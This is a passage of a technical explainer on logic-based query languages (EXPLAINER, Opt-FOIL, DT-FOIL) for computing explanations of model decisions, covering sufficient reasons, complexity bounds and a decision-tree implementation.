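Suppose the model is the loan tree, x is (1,1,1) and y is (1,?,1). We can check that y is sufficient by walking down the tree, so the first part of the query needs no solver. The second part is whether a sufficient reason with at most one value exists. With that bound, the earlier formula, f3 AND (f1 OR f2), is unsatisfiable, so the answer to the whole query is "yes". If y were the whole input (1,1,1), the bound would be two values and the solver would return a smaller reason, so the answer would be "no".

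Some queries can need more than one SAT call. For example, a user may ask whether (1,?,1) is a smallest reason for the approval of (1,1,1) and whether the refusal of (0,0,0) has a shorter one. The answer to both is yes if the formula for the first condition is unsatisfiable and the formula for the second is satisfiable. Both conditions hold here, and the shorter reason for the refusal is the missing income alone. In general, no single formula can replace such a pair of calls unless NP = coNP.

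The difficulty of deciding feature relevancy, that is, whether a feature occurs in some subset-minimal reason, depends on the type of model. The query is Sigma-2-complete for several types, but on a decision tree it takes at most one solver call. EXPLAINER expresses it in the second layer: some sufficient reason contains the feature and stops being sufficient when the feature is removed.

The layer gives only an upper limit. On a tree, this query can be answered without a solver, using the lists of features that block each wrong leaf. A feature is relevant exactly when it is on a list that contains no other list. For the applicant (0,1,1), the lists are {x1, x3}, {x2} and {x3}. The first contains the third, so only the guarantor and the income are relevant.

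A query written in logic can still express the wrong condition. Arenas and colleagues define a necessary feature as one that occurs in every sufficient reason, but their query for it seems to lack a negation. As printed, it is true for any feature that at least one sufficient reason leaves out. For (1,1,1), it would therefore return the house and the guarantor instead of the income.

### Opt-FOIL

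A fixed number of solver calls is enough to check whether a given explanation satisfies an EXPLAINER query, but finding such an explanation can be harder. Searching for an x that satisfies the query adds a "there is" in front of it, and if the query contains an unrestricted "for all", the result can be a Sigma-2 problem. Arenas and colleagues construct an EXPLAINER query for which no algorithm with polynomially many solver calls can find an answer on decision trees, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

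They therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, for computing explanations. A query in Opt-FOIL has two parts: a condition from EXPLAINER's second layer, which says what counts as an explanation, and an order from the first layer, which says which explanations are better. The answer is an explanation such that no other is better. The same condition can be combined with different orders:

- With "x is a sufficient reason" and the order ≺, the answer is a smallest sufficient reason.
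- With the same condition and the order "x is a proper part of y", it is a subset-minimal one.
- With "x is a full input with the other output" and an order that prefers fewer changes, it is a nearest counterfactual.

A query that reverses the last order and requires the same output finds the largest number of features that can change without affecting the decision. A condition can also require a sufficient reason for two inputs at once, or one that differs from a reason the user has already seen. An order can ignore a chosen feature, such as gender, when it compares explanations.

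The algorithm first uses the solver to find any explanation that meets the condition. It then repeatedly searches for one that is better than the last, and stops when the formula is unsatisfiable. In a search for a smallest sufficient reason for (1,1,1), the solver might first return all three values and then (1,?,1). The third formula requires a reason with at most one value and is unsatisfiable, so (1,?,1) is a smallest reason.

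This algorithm avoids the problem with EXPLAINER because when a candidate explanation isn't optimal, the solver can return a better one, which becomes the next candidate.

The number of improvements also has to be polynomial, although there are 3^n partial inputs. For the order ≺, there can be at most n improvements, since each removes at least one value. Arenas and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for every order that the first layer can express. The bound again holds because only counts matter. Suppose an order that refers to no particular features ranked (1,?,?) ahead of (?,1,?). Swapping the first two features would then rank (?,1,?) ahead of (1,?,?), which is a contradiction. More generally, a series of improvements can't contain two partial inputs with the same numbers of 0s, 1s and open features. With 784 features, there are only 308,505 such combinations. An order that refers to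 particular inputs has more combinations, but still polynomially many.

Computing an Opt-FOIL answer is therefore in FP^NP, the class of functions that a polynomial-time program can compute with calls to an NP oracle. In the proof, the oracle answers only "yes" or "no", so reading off one explanation takes up to 2n calls. A SAT solver needs only one call for this step because it returns a satisfying assignment.

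### The condition on AllPos and AllNeg

All these bounds, except the one for the atomic layer, require that a program can check AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time. For a decision tree, one pass over the tree is enough. The bounds also hold for deterministic decomposable Boolean circuits. In these circuits, NOT gates apply only to input features, the parts joined by an AND gate never share a feature (decomposable), and the parts joined by an OR gate are never true together (deterministic).

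The loan model x3 AND (x1 OR x2) isn't deterministic, because an applicant can have both a house and a guarantor. But it can be rewritten as

x3 AND (x1 OR (NOT x1 AND x2))

A program can now calculate the share of completions whose output is 1 in a single pass. It multiplies shares at AND gates, since the parts are independent, and adds them at OR gates, since the parts don't overlap. For (?,?,1), the share is 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4, so income alone is not sufficient. For (1,?,1), the share is 1. AllPos holds when the share is 1, and AllNeg holds when it is 0.

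The condition also holds when the model is a CNF formula with at most two literals per clause, or a Horn formula, which is a CNF formula with at most one unnegated literal per clause. CNF formulas in general meet only half of the condition, because AllPos takes polynomial time but AllNeg is coNP-complete. The bounds still apply to queries that don't use AllNeg, including the query for a nearest counterfactual.

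For random forests and neural networks, both checks are coNP-hard. The second layer's query "there is a partial input with at most k values such that all completions agree" then contains a "for all" that no fast check can replace. It is in Sigma-2 instead of NP, and Sigma-2-complete for multilayer perceptrons and tree ensembles. The same reasoning applies to every layer that uses the two predicates:

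| Queries | AllPos and AllNeg in polynomial time | Any model that runs in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic layer | P | P |
| Quantified layer | NP, one solver call | Sigma-2 |
| Full EXPLAINER | Boolean hierarchy, a fixed number of solver calls | a fixed number of Sigma-2 questions |
| Opt-FOIL | FP^NP, polynomially many solver calls | polynomially many Sigma-2 questions |

The Opt-FOIL algorithm would still work on a neural network and would need no more improvement steps than before. But each step could require a counterexample-guided search, which makes exponentially many solver calls in the worst case.

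Some queries are easier than the last column indicates. The query for a nearest counterfactual uses AllPos only on full inputs, where checking it takes one run of the model, so a polynomial number of solver calls is enough for neural networks too. The deletion algorithm likewise finds a subset-minimal reason with one solver call per feature. The condition on AllPos and AllNeg guarantees the bounds for every query in the language, but a particular query may meet them even when the condition fails.

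A user could try to meet the condition by converting a forest into a deterministic decomposable circuit. Such a circuit always exists, but it can be exponentially large. Unless P = NP, no program can always produce one in polynomial time, because the sufficiency check for forests, which is coNP-complete, could then be solved in polynomial time too.

### An implementation for decision trees

*A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) describes a program built for an earlier family of languages. The family's basic language, DT-FOIL, restricts quantifiers to the nodes and leaves of the tree, so a program can check every case in polynomial time. For example, AllPos(x) means that every leaf compatible with x outputs 1. The extensions Q-DT-FOIL and Opt-DT-FOIL correspond to full EXPLAINER and Opt-FOIL, respectively, and have the same bounds on solver calls.

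The program translates each predicate separately and then joins the results. Each variable x in a query gets three propositional variables per feature, one each for the values 0, 1 and open, so an image with 784 pixels needs 2,352 for each x. AllPos uses the same reachability clauses as the encoding for smallest reasons. The comparison ≼ uses counters whose size grows with the square of the number of features, so the same image needs roughly 600,000 variables and clauses. When a query begins with "for all", the program searches for a counterexample.

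Negation requires some care because the encoding includes clauses that make sure every feature is 0, 1 or open. If the program negated these along with the rest, the solver could satisfy the result with a meaningless partial input in which some feature has none of these values. Arenas and colleagues therefore keep these clauses separate and negate only the ones that express the query's meaning.

They report running times on the order of seconds for trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. Each plotted time is an average over 24 random datasets and eight inputs. The time to find a subset-minimal reason depends strongly on the size of the tree, whereas the time to find the largest change that preserves the output seems to depend only on the number of features. The datasets have random features and outputs, so running times may differ for trees trained on real data.

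Arenas and colleagues also ran queries on trees with 500 leaves that recognize handwritten digits. Adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 was enough to change the output of one tree. For an image of an 8, flipping every pixel left the output unchanged. The same program produced both answers, using a different condition and order in each query.

The program can't handle every query the languages allow. It covers all the examples in the paper, but a new relation between partial inputs may need a new encoding. The general method for such relations counts as polynomial-time only because data complexity ignores a factor that depends on the query, which here is prohibitively large. The program also handles only features with two values and models with two outputs. Arenas and colleagues suggest reusing learned clauses between calls to speed up the search for better explanations.

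The 2026 paper on EXPLAINER reports no experiments, so its extension from decision trees to circuits is so far a theoretical result.
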